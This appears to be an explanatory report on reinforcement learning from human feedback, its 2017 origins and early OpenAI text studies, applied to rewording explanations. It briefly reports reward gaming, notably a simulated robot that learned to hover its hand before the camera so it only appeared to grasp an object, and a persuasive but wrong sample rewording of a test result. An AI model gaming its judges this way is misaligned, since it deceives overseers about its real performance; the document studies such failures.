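# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for shaping text and rewording explanations

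## What the method does and what it means to reword an explanation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare two or more outputs and pick the best, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. Researchers developed the method for goals that are hard to write down. They tried it first on simulated robots and video games, then on text. It became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and credited RLHF in the announcement. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as one of several stages in turning a raw language model into a usable assistant.

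People often ask AI assistants to reword an explanation for a particular reader, such as a patient or a new colleague. The new version should suit that reader and keep the original meaning. Whether RLHF can train a model to do this well depends on how the method works and on what counts as a good rewording.

### From next words to imitation

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. After "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), most of the probability should fall on "Berlin". Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model outputs only probabilities, and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) notes that text appears only when a program samples from them. The program draws one token, adds it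 to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The same request can therefore produce different answers. Training changes the probabilities, making some answers more likely and others less likely.

Pretraining, the first round of training, sets those probabilities from billions of words of books, encyclopedias and web pages. A model at this stage continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. Lambert gives a large pretrained model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. A model with further training gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

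The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like them. This teaches the question-and-answer format and much else, but it treats all departures from the examples alike. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the training objective doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. In a medical leaflet, for example, writing "sick" for "ill" does no harm, but swapping two percentages may do a great deal. The objective also pushes the model to copy the poor examples along with the good ones.

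### One turn of the loop

Reinforcement learning trains a program with scores instead of example answers. The program tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The policy is the rule by which the program acts. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. In the standard setup, a whole answer counts as one action and receives one reward.

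Suppose the task is to summarise posts from an internet forum, as it was for Stiennon and colleagues. The researchers start with a supervised fine-tuned model. They sample several summaries of each post from this model, and perhaps from others. A person then reads two summaries of the same post and marks the better one. Each such judgement is called a comparison.

The next step is to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a whole text instead of probabilities for the next word. Training adjusts it until the summaries that people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score summaries nobody has read, which is necessary because reinforcement learning requires far more judgements than people can supply. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called direct human scoring "prohibitively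 expensive" for that reason in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

In the last step, optimisation, the policy writes summaries of further posts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the kinds of summary that score well more likely. No person needs to look at these summaries. The cycle can then repeat, with new comparisons of the new policy's outputs, a new reward model and another round of optimisation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this repetition, though most of its comparisons came from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

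The reward model approximates human judgement from a limited set of texts, so a policy trained hard against it can drift towards odd outputs that score well but are useful to nobody. The standard safeguard is the KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Researchers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities depart from the copy's. A large penalty weight, written beta, keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small one lets it move further to increase the reward. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

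### Why people compare

Some goals can be written as a line of code. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Nobody can write such a line for another of his examples, a short poem about a goldfish, and "a clear explanation for this reader" is more like the poem. ROUGE, a common formula for scoring summaries, measures word overlap with a summary that a person wrote, but Stiennon and colleagues cite several critics who found that it correlates poorly with human judgement.

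People can often recognise what they cannot specify or even do themselves. Christiano and colleagues built their method for such tasks, including movements of a simulated robot that no human could demonstrate. They asked for comparisons because people found these easier to give than absolute scores in some domains. The same seems likely for explanations, since it is usually easier to say which of two paragraphs is clearer than to decide whether one deserves a six or a seven. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

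Although comparisons are convenient, they only show which of two answers a person prefers, and both may be wrong. They also don't record the reasons for the choice, so a reward model trained on thousands of them cannot easily separate a preference for accuracy from one for warmth or length. The choices also depend on who makes them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. When the method is used to reword explanations, the person comparing them is often not the eventual reader, and the two may know very different things.

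### What a rewording has to keep

The source explanation is the text someone wants put in other words. A rewording is a new version of it, written for a particular reader and meant to say the same thing. Requests categorized as "rewrite" made up 6.6% of the customer prompts in the reward-model data of Ouyang and colleagues, although that category includes jobs such as turning the summary of a play into an outline for a commercial.

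The closest research field is automatic text simplification. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion, 2026) defines it as making a text simpler for a target audience while retaining the original meaning. The intended audiences are people with cognitive disabilities, people with low literacy and second-language learners. Rewording an explanation is slightly broader, since a specialist may want a more technical version. Summarising is different because a summary may leave things out on purpose.

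Meaning preservation is one of three properties of a rewording that are easy to confuse. A rewording preserves meaning when it keeps every claim in the source unaltered and adds none. Some working definitions are less strict. *DETECT* (2025), which concerns German simplifications, grades meaning from 0 to 100 and lets a text omit "only the least important details". The strict definition is safer for explanations, because the argument may depend on a detail that looks minor.

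Ease of reading is how little effort it takes to read a text. It depends on vocabulary, sentence length and order, and it varies with the reader, so a sentence that a nurse understands immediately may confuse a patient. A text can be easy to read and still be false. The judging instructions in *CARE* (2026) separate meaning, fluency and simplicity, and they require whoever scores fluency to ignore differences in meaning. A false but fluent sentence can therefore get full marks for fluency, which is appropriate as long as someone also scores its meaning.

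An explanation of a computer system's decision is faithful if it gives the real reasons for that decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose engineers train one program to make decisions and a second to explain them, using examples of explanations written by people. The second program may write very convincing text, but nothing ensures that the text reflects what the first program did. The paper gives the example of a judge who relies on such text when weighing whether an offender is likely to reoffend, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. The problem persists in newer systems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss the computations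 behind a language model's output. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they test faithfulness with indirect measures, each of which relies on its own assumptions.

If an explanation is unfaithful, meaning it gives the wrong reasons for a system's decision, even a perfect rewording keeps the error and spreads it to more people.

The vocabulary is needlessly confusing. Stiennon and colleagues judge a summary by how "faithfully" it conveys the post, and *CARE* uses the same word for keeping the original meaning. Both uses refer to what this report defines as meaning preservation.

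The properties also differ in what a judge needs to check them. A suitable reader can judge ease of reading from the text alone. Checking whether the meaning is preserved also requires the source, and a judge who understands both texts. Checking faithfulness requires evidence about the system itself, which neither text contains. A person who compares two rewordings without seeing the source can therefore say which reads better, but perhaps very little else.

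### A positive test result in three wordings

A disease affects 1% of people. A test for it detects 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

The answer is about 9%, which surprises most people at first, but counting cases makes it easier to understand. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. So of the roughly 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill. The healthy group is so much larger that even a modest error rate produces most of the positives. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) uses the same figures for mammograms.

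A patient with no training in statistics asks a model to reword this explanation: "The disease affects 1% of people. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy people. A positive result therefore means about a 9% chance of having the disease." The model offers three rewordings.

- A: "Picture 1,000 people taking this test. Ten of them have the disease, and the test flags nine of the ten. The other 990 are healthy, but it flags about 89 of them too. So of the 98 or so people with a positive result, only nine are ill. Your chance of having the disease is about 9%."
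- B: "A positive result is worrying, and it's natural to feel anxious. This is a good test: it catches 90% of people who have the disease. That means you are 90% likely to be ill. Your doctor will be with you at every step."
- C: "Given a prevalence of 0.01, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.09, the positive predictive value is approximately 0.09."

Rewording A is plain and correct. Feufel and colleagues explain that counts of people help because they show how rare the disease is and leave the reader fewer steps to calculate. Rewording C is also correct, but it is useless to this patient because understanding it requires knowing what a positive predictive value is.

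B reads as easily as A and is kinder, but it is wrong by a factor of ten. It presents the chance that an ill person tests positive as the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* notes that medical students and professionals often confuse these two quantities and also neglect how common the disease is. B leaves out the 1% and the 9%, so a patient who sees only B has no way to notice the mistake. A labeler in a hurry might well choose B over C, and perhaps over A.

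Crude checks against the source do not settle the matter either. A check that only matched numbers could mark A down and let B through. The figures 990, 89 and 98 in A do not appear in the source, but they follow from it by arithmetic, so A adds no new claim. The "90%" in B does appear in the source, but it is attached to a different claim.

None of this shows whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the number was actually produced. Suppose hospital software gave the patient the 9% figure, and the source explanation attributes it to the calculation above. If the software instead looked up the patient's age in a fixed table, the source is unfaithful. A would then preserve the source's meaning exactly and read easily, but still misinform the patient about where the number came from.

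### Whose judgement the reward contains

Some work that trains models to reword text with reinforcement learning uses human comparisons, but most uses automatic rewards, which a program computes without asking anyone which output is better. For example, Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues reward a model with SARI, which checks the words a simplification adds, deletes and keeps against versions that people wrote. They also penalize the model for copying the source and for running on too long. Nobody judges the model's outputs during training. The researchers chose SARI because no measure for Catalan works without references, and they acknowledge that it does not correlate well with human judgement.

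Comparisons can also come from machines. Lambert reports that many teams avoid the cost of human data by having another language model choose between outputs. The optimisation step may look identical in all these cases, but the name RLHF fits only training on a reward learned from human judgements. The source of the reward also affects what a high score means. A high SARI score means that the wording resembles the references, while a high score from a reward model fitted to human comparisons means that the labelers would probably have liked the text. Neither score shows whether the patient understands the test result, so someone has to check that with the patient.

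## The 2017 experiments with comparisons of video clips

By 2017 reinforcement learning had produced impressive results, mostly on tasks where somebody could write down the reward. In a video game, for example, the score can serve as the reward. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where this is harder. The reward would have to be some function of a robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how anyone would write that function. A rough substitute often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without doing the job.

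Demonstrations avoid this problem for some tasks. A person performs the task, and a program copies the performance or infers a reward from it. For movements that nobody could demonstrate, the team wanted to rely on judges who needed no expertise and only had to recognise success. The training algorithms needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so the team had to reduce the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude.

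### Earlier systems

The team credited several predecessors for the basic approach. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had robot swarms in mind, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and an expert can't say what any single robot should be rewarded for. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The program then updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and chooses the next behaviour to show. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small simulated problems, getting a car up a hill and treating cancer.

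Also in 2012, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short clips that start from the same situation, because they thought experts would find these more manageable. One of their methods chose questions by drawing two policies that fit the answers so far and asking about a situation where the two behave differently. The "expert" in their experiments was a program that already knew the target behaviour, so they did not test whether people could judge the clips.

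*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a system called TAMER, in which a person watches the agent (the program that acts) and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing buttons. A model learns to predict these signals, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest prediction. An earlier paper, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), reports that an agent trained this way to play Tetris cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game. Live ratings suit tasks that an agent can learn quickly, but not a game that takes thousands of hours of play.

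The 2017 work added scale. By its account, Akrour's group had handled small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games in which the networks' only input was the screen. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but the total human time rose less than tenfold because people compared short clips rather than whole performances. Christiano and colleagues did not call the method RLHF. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace it to "preference-based reinforcement learning", which two groups, including Akrour's, introduced independently in 2011, and note that the name RLHF came later.

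### Three processes at once

The system has two learned parts. The policy controls the robot or plays the game, and the reward model scores each moment of what happens. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
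3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, or in the Atari games on the latest 3,000.

The three processes run at the same time, so the policy keeps training while the person compares clips. The reward therefore changes during training, and the team chose algorithms that can handle this.

Each clip lasted between one and two seconds. The judges were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of the task and, for Atari, were told to play the game for five minutes first. Then they picked the clip "in which better things happen", based only on events they saw in it. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. A judge could also click "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which made the system discard the pair.

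To predict a choice, the reward model adds up its scores over each clip, and its confidence grows with the gap between the two totals. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players gives the probability that one beats the other. People make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer, but the basic formula implies that they almost never pick the worse clip when the gap is large. The team therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. Half of those would still favor the better clip, so the model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence. Without that limit, one mistaken answer on an easy pair could badly distort the scores.

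The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each network trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, and the system averaged their normalised scores. The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict the person's choice, and showed the pairs on which the predictions differed most. The reasoning is that the system learns little from an answer that all the networks already predict.

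The researchers tried to ensure that agents could learn the goal only from the comparisons. Robot simulations often end when the robot falls over, which can itself teach an agent that falling is bad, so they made every episode the same length. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They removed a penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) from the robots' official reward because a person watching a clip can't see torque. This is a general limit of the method, since a comparison can convey only what the judge can perceive.

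### Robots and Atari games

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid during training and used afterwards to grade the results. For each task they also trained one agent on synthetic comparisons, in which a program always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and another on the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The eight robot tasks included balancing a pendulum and making various simulated bodies move to the right. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all of them, though training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those that received the true reward. The researchers tentatively suggest that the learned reward gives credit for any behavior that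 usually leads to success, and so offers more guidance along the way. On the Ant task, human comparisons clearly worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because the judges had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

These robot results warrant some caution. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs. On two of the eight tasks, one of the authors judged the clips.

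Results on the seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or approach ordinary reinforcement learning. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic comparisons improved a good deal but never matched it. Human comparisons were usually as good as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that human comparisons may have done worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked uneven hours, which concentrated the labels in a few stages of training.

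Qbert was the clearest failure. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of this game, in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. The authors suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), says that the system "failed to work at all" on a couple of games, naming Qbert and Breakout.

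In the racing game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human judges' choices between clips outperformed the one trained on the real score. An agent that plays at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely receives the reward it needs to learn, but the judges preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking.

### A backflip in under an hour

The method is meant for goals that have no score, and the team tried three. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Another robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted its driving.

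According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during that hour of judging. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a backflip they thought much less elegant. The backflip is the best illustration of the case for comparisons, but it is one demonstration, assessed by eye. DeepMind's announcement presents it as something a non-expert could teach, whereas the paper states that its authors gave the feedback for all three new behaviours.

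The longer version of the paper includes a rough cost estimate for one Atari run. A day on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little, since computing already cost nearly as much as the labour, but this conclusion depends on the judgements being very quick and low-paid.

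A quick judgement can also be wrong, and training can reinforce the error. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges, who saw a flat image, rewarded this. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Rewording B of the positive test result could win a careless judge's approval in much the same way.

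### Taking the method apart

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed or changed one feature at a time and trained again. These tests, known as ablations, all used synthetic comparisons, so they provide more evidence about the learning algorithm than about the people.

The most instructive experiment stopped collecting comparisons after the beginning of training. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and each scores when the other misses. Some agents trained only on early comparisons learned to avoid losing points but never to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" explains that the policy's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. Presumably a beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few,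 so early comparisons include plenty of examples of what to avoid. Leike and colleagues add that the reward model's predictions may be too high for situations on which it has had no feedback. Both accounts support the paper's recommendation to keep collecting human feedback while the policy trains.

Another ablation replaced clips with single frames. Christiano and colleagues ran it only on the robot tasks, where single frames would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same result. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge clips of different lengths. Judges needed a moment to understand any clip, and in early experiments, cutting clips below one or two seconds saved them hardly any time.

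The researchers also tried training the reward model on scores instead of comparisons, by having it predict the exact true reward of each clip. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than predicting comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari neither approach was consistently better. A program supplied perfect scores, so the test doesn't measure whether people give better comparisons than scores. On that question, the researchers relied on their own experience that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

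Choosing questions by disagreement was the weakest part of the design. It did worse than picking pairs at random on some tasks, and the researchers called their version a crude approximation. But *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) later tested a newer algorithm with simulated judges and found that questions chosen for uncertainty beat random ones on a four-legged walking task, even though more of them ended in ties. Asking more questions early on, as the 2017 system did, brought no big gain. Performance often suffered badly when a simulated judge gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

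### What carried over to text

The core of the method stayed almost the same when researchers applied it to language. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which describes the forum-post experiments, still uses comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

Judges of summaries compare whole texts rather than short segments like the 2017 clips, and the policy receives one reward at the end of each text instead of a score for every moment. There is little alternative for rewordings, since a sentence that looks wrong by itself may be correct given the next one. But reading two paragraphs and checking them against a source takes far longer than watching two clips, so the 2017 estimate of the labour required doesn't apply to text.

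The starting point also changed. The robots and game players began with random behaviour, and people compared their first attempts. People couldn't usefully compare summaries made of random words, so the summarising policy started from a supervised fine-tuned model. The researchers also added the KL penalty, which would make little sense for Hopper because the robot had to move far from its initial behaviour to do a backflip.

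Ouyang and colleagues only partly adopted continuous labelling, taking most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. This is uncomfortably similar to the set-up that produced the endless Pong rallies, though the KL penalty offers some protection.

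## First uses on text: style, summaries and instructions

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI published three studies that applied the method, previously used on robots and games, to text. The tasks expanded from continuing a story cheerfully to summarising, and then to following almost any written request. Stiennon and colleagues credit similar work by Böhm and colleagues, who in 2019 learned a reward from human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. The OpenAI studies are easier to follow as a history because each described its failures in enough detail for researchers to change their approach in the next one.

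### Cheerful and vivid continuations

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 continue short excerpts from books. The model had 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each excerpt it wrote four continuations of about a sentence, and a contractor chose the most positive and happy one in one task and the most vividly descriptive one in the other. The team offered four options because reading the excerpt takes effort, and someone who has already read it can judge a few more continuations with little extra work.

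After training on 5,000 such choices, the model produced continuations that labelers preferred to those of the original GPT-2 88% of the time for positivity and 86% for description. Three people voted on each excerpt. Using 20,000 choices made no clear difference.

The team also trained a model on an automatic reward for positivity, which came from a program trained to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases, so the review-based reward was apparently a poor measure of positivity in stories. The comparison somewhat favours the human-trained model, since the final judges came from the same labeling company as the people who had supplied its training data. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", because it can only show that the model fits the labelers.

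So few labels were probably enough because GPT-2 could already distinguish cheerful from gloomy prose. The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2, so it only had to learn which of the two to reward. The researchers point to earlier work in which a model trained only to predict text could learn to classify sentiment from a handful of examples. The KL penalty also helped by holding the policy close to ordinary book prose, which kept the text coherent and on topic while labelers judged the style. It made no difference whether the labelers saw only the original model's continuations or also new ones from the model in training.

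In one excerpt, three people walk up to a police counter where a senior constable is studying some papers. The original GPT-2 continues with plain dialogue. In one of the trained model's versions, the constable "stood up and smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased to see them". The trained model made the story more cheerful by changing what happens in it. That is fine in fiction, which has no facts to preserve, but a model trained with the same reward could make a medical explanation more cheerful by giving better news than the facts support.

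### The summariser that copied

Summarising was harder. The researchers used Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and collected up to 60,000 human choices among four summaries for each model. The result was what they call a "smart copier", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped uninformative openings. On Reddit posts overall, 28.3% of its summaries began with the post's first three words, but this fell to 0.2% when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so human feedback may explain little of this behaviour.

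OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports how much each model copied and how often its summaries were accurate. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 texts of each kind.

| Training of GPT-2 | New sentences, forum posts | New sentences, news | Accurate, forum posts | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
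| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that wrote their own sentences often made errors, such as swapping names or merging two statements into a false one. Copying from the source avoided these errors. Labelers had instructions to reject information that did not appear in the source, but none that discouraged copying. The original GPT-2 copied occasionally, and those summaries were accurate, so the labelers' choices reinforced copying.

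That explanation leaves out the labelers' preference for the copied summaries, which they chose over the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on forum posts and 84% on news. On both kinds of text, labelers narrowly preferred the source's first three sentences to the trained model's summary. OpenAI reports that the researchers disagreed with the labelers and found the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers suspected that labelers wanted to work quickly and had settled on the shortcut of choosing whatever had been copied.

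The agreement figures are low, and the paper reports them inconsistently. Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. In the main text, researchers and labelers agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on forum summaries. An appendix table instead gives those figures for pairs of labelers, and gives 44% and 38% for a researcher paired with a labeler. If the table is right, labelers agreed with each other about summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers, as one would expect if the labelers shared a shortcut.

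Labelers agreed poorly on sentiment too, yet the sentiment training worked. Random disagreement tends to average out over thousands of choices, but when many labelers take the same shortcut, the model only learns that shortcut more thoroughly with more labels.

Labelers who check a rewording only for accuracy would also encourage copying, because an unchanged explanation preserves the meaning perfectly, even though it doesn't help the reader who asked. The Catalan simplification work addresses this directly by penalizing copying.

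### Labels gathered during training

The summarising models also needed a more elaborate way of collecting data. A reward model trained only on the original GPT-2's summaries learned from mostly inaccurate ones, and was then used to score a policy that wrote quite differently. The same problem caused the endless Pong rallies of 2017. The system therefore kept sending labelers new summaries from the current policy, and retrained the reward model 19 times during training. Labelers preferred the resulting forum summaries to those of a model trained without these new labels, which were often inaccurate. They did so 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, and 64% according to its results table.

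These comparisons between training runs are noisy. On forum posts, for instance, labelers 60% of the time preferred the model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000, probably because of luck in the individual runs. Ziegler and colleagues could not afford to repeat runs with human labelers.

Because labels were collected continuously, they had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time to check them, and a bug in any component stopped the whole system. By the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The team concluded that it would be better to collect a large batch of labels, train on it, and then have people label the new policy's outputs for the next batch.

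The researchers also gave advice about labeling. An early version asked for scores from 1 to 10, but two good labelers would use the scale differently, and scores drifted as the policy changed. When labelers chose the best of four summaries, they could honestly disagree about whether an accurate summary that missed the point was better than a complete but repetitive one. The researchers suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, since people may agree that a summary has a fault even if they disagree about which fault is worst.

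### Closer supervision, better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labeling by collecting comparisons in batches, as the 2019 study had recommended, and working closely with the labelers. New labelers went through paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterwards they could ask questions in a shared chat room or on video calls. The researchers kept checking agreement and dismissed the weakest performers.

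Before comparing two summaries, and without having seen the post, labelers also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This revealed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would have missed. The same step would suit rewordings well, since their readers may never see the source.

The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. On one subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Labelers and researchers were choosing between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and the figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2019.

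Copied summaries give better evidence that the labelers judged differently. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a forum post to the reference summary 97% of the time. In the new study, this kind of copying did poorly on forum posts.

On news articles, however, the new labelers still preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. The researchers checked a sample of 143 judgements and mostly agreed with the labelers. In 20 cases the labelers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. The references came from "highlights" on the news sites, apparently written for readers who had already seen the headline. So some of the labelers' apparent laziness in 2019 may have been sound judgement of bad references.

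#### The main result and the effect of length

The study trained policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the references. The larger policy did better still. In separate ratings, 45% of its summaries received the top overall score, compared with 23% of the references, and the biggest gain was in coverage of the important information.

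Some of that advantage came from length. The trained policies tended to write close to the maximum of 48 tokens, and a longer summary can include more information. To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and how the lengths compared, then used it to predict choices between summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the policies' preference rate against the references fell by about five percentage points, leaving the larger policy at about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

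The reward model had learned the same preference. When labelers' edits improved and shortened a summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. It was much better at detecting errors about who did what. When researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, it scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, so it was almost certainly responding to more than fluency.

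The study lacks an important comparison with a model trained to imitate summaries that skilled people had written with equal care and at equal cost. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect such summaries. The labelers spent thousands of hours on their judgements, whereas the reference summaries were whatever Reddit users had typed at the end of their posts. The result therefore shows that training on careful judgements works better than imitating casually written summaries, but it leaves open how much of the gain came from using comparisons.

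#### When accuracy and coverage conflict

Labelers compared two summaries of a post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, she fears she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law, and her bridal party is hard to organise. Summary A says that she is unsure whether to try on dresses, which she never said, and that she has doubts about her bridal party. Summary B mentions only that she expects to become "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers judged B entirely accurate, but it leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

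Either A or B is a defensible choice as a summary. Both would fail as rewordings, because A changes a claim and B omits several. The labelers' instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, with clarity above accuracy. Instructions for judging rewordings would need to put accuracy above clarity.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to almost any request a customer might make. They started from GPT-3, in sizes up to 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their three training stages became the standard recipe. The first, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers and from labelers, who also wrote the answers. In the second, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.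 The third stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 more customer prompts.

About 40 contractors did the labeling, chosen with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognized harmful content and how often they agreed with the researchers. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but usually only one of them judged each comparison, to save money. They had to guess what the customer wanted from the prompt alone and did not know who would read the answer, which makes an explanation much harder to judge.

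#### What labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few well-chosen examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model that had gone through only the first stage is more telling, because it isolates what the second and third stages added. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time.

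The researchers also hired labelers who had supplied no training data, to test whether the models had learned only the tastes of the original 40 people. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models were nearly as accurate at predicting the choices of labelers outside their training data (69.6%) as those of labelers inside it (72.4%). However, the new labelers came from the same hiring platforms, so these results are weak evidence about readers with very different backgrounds.

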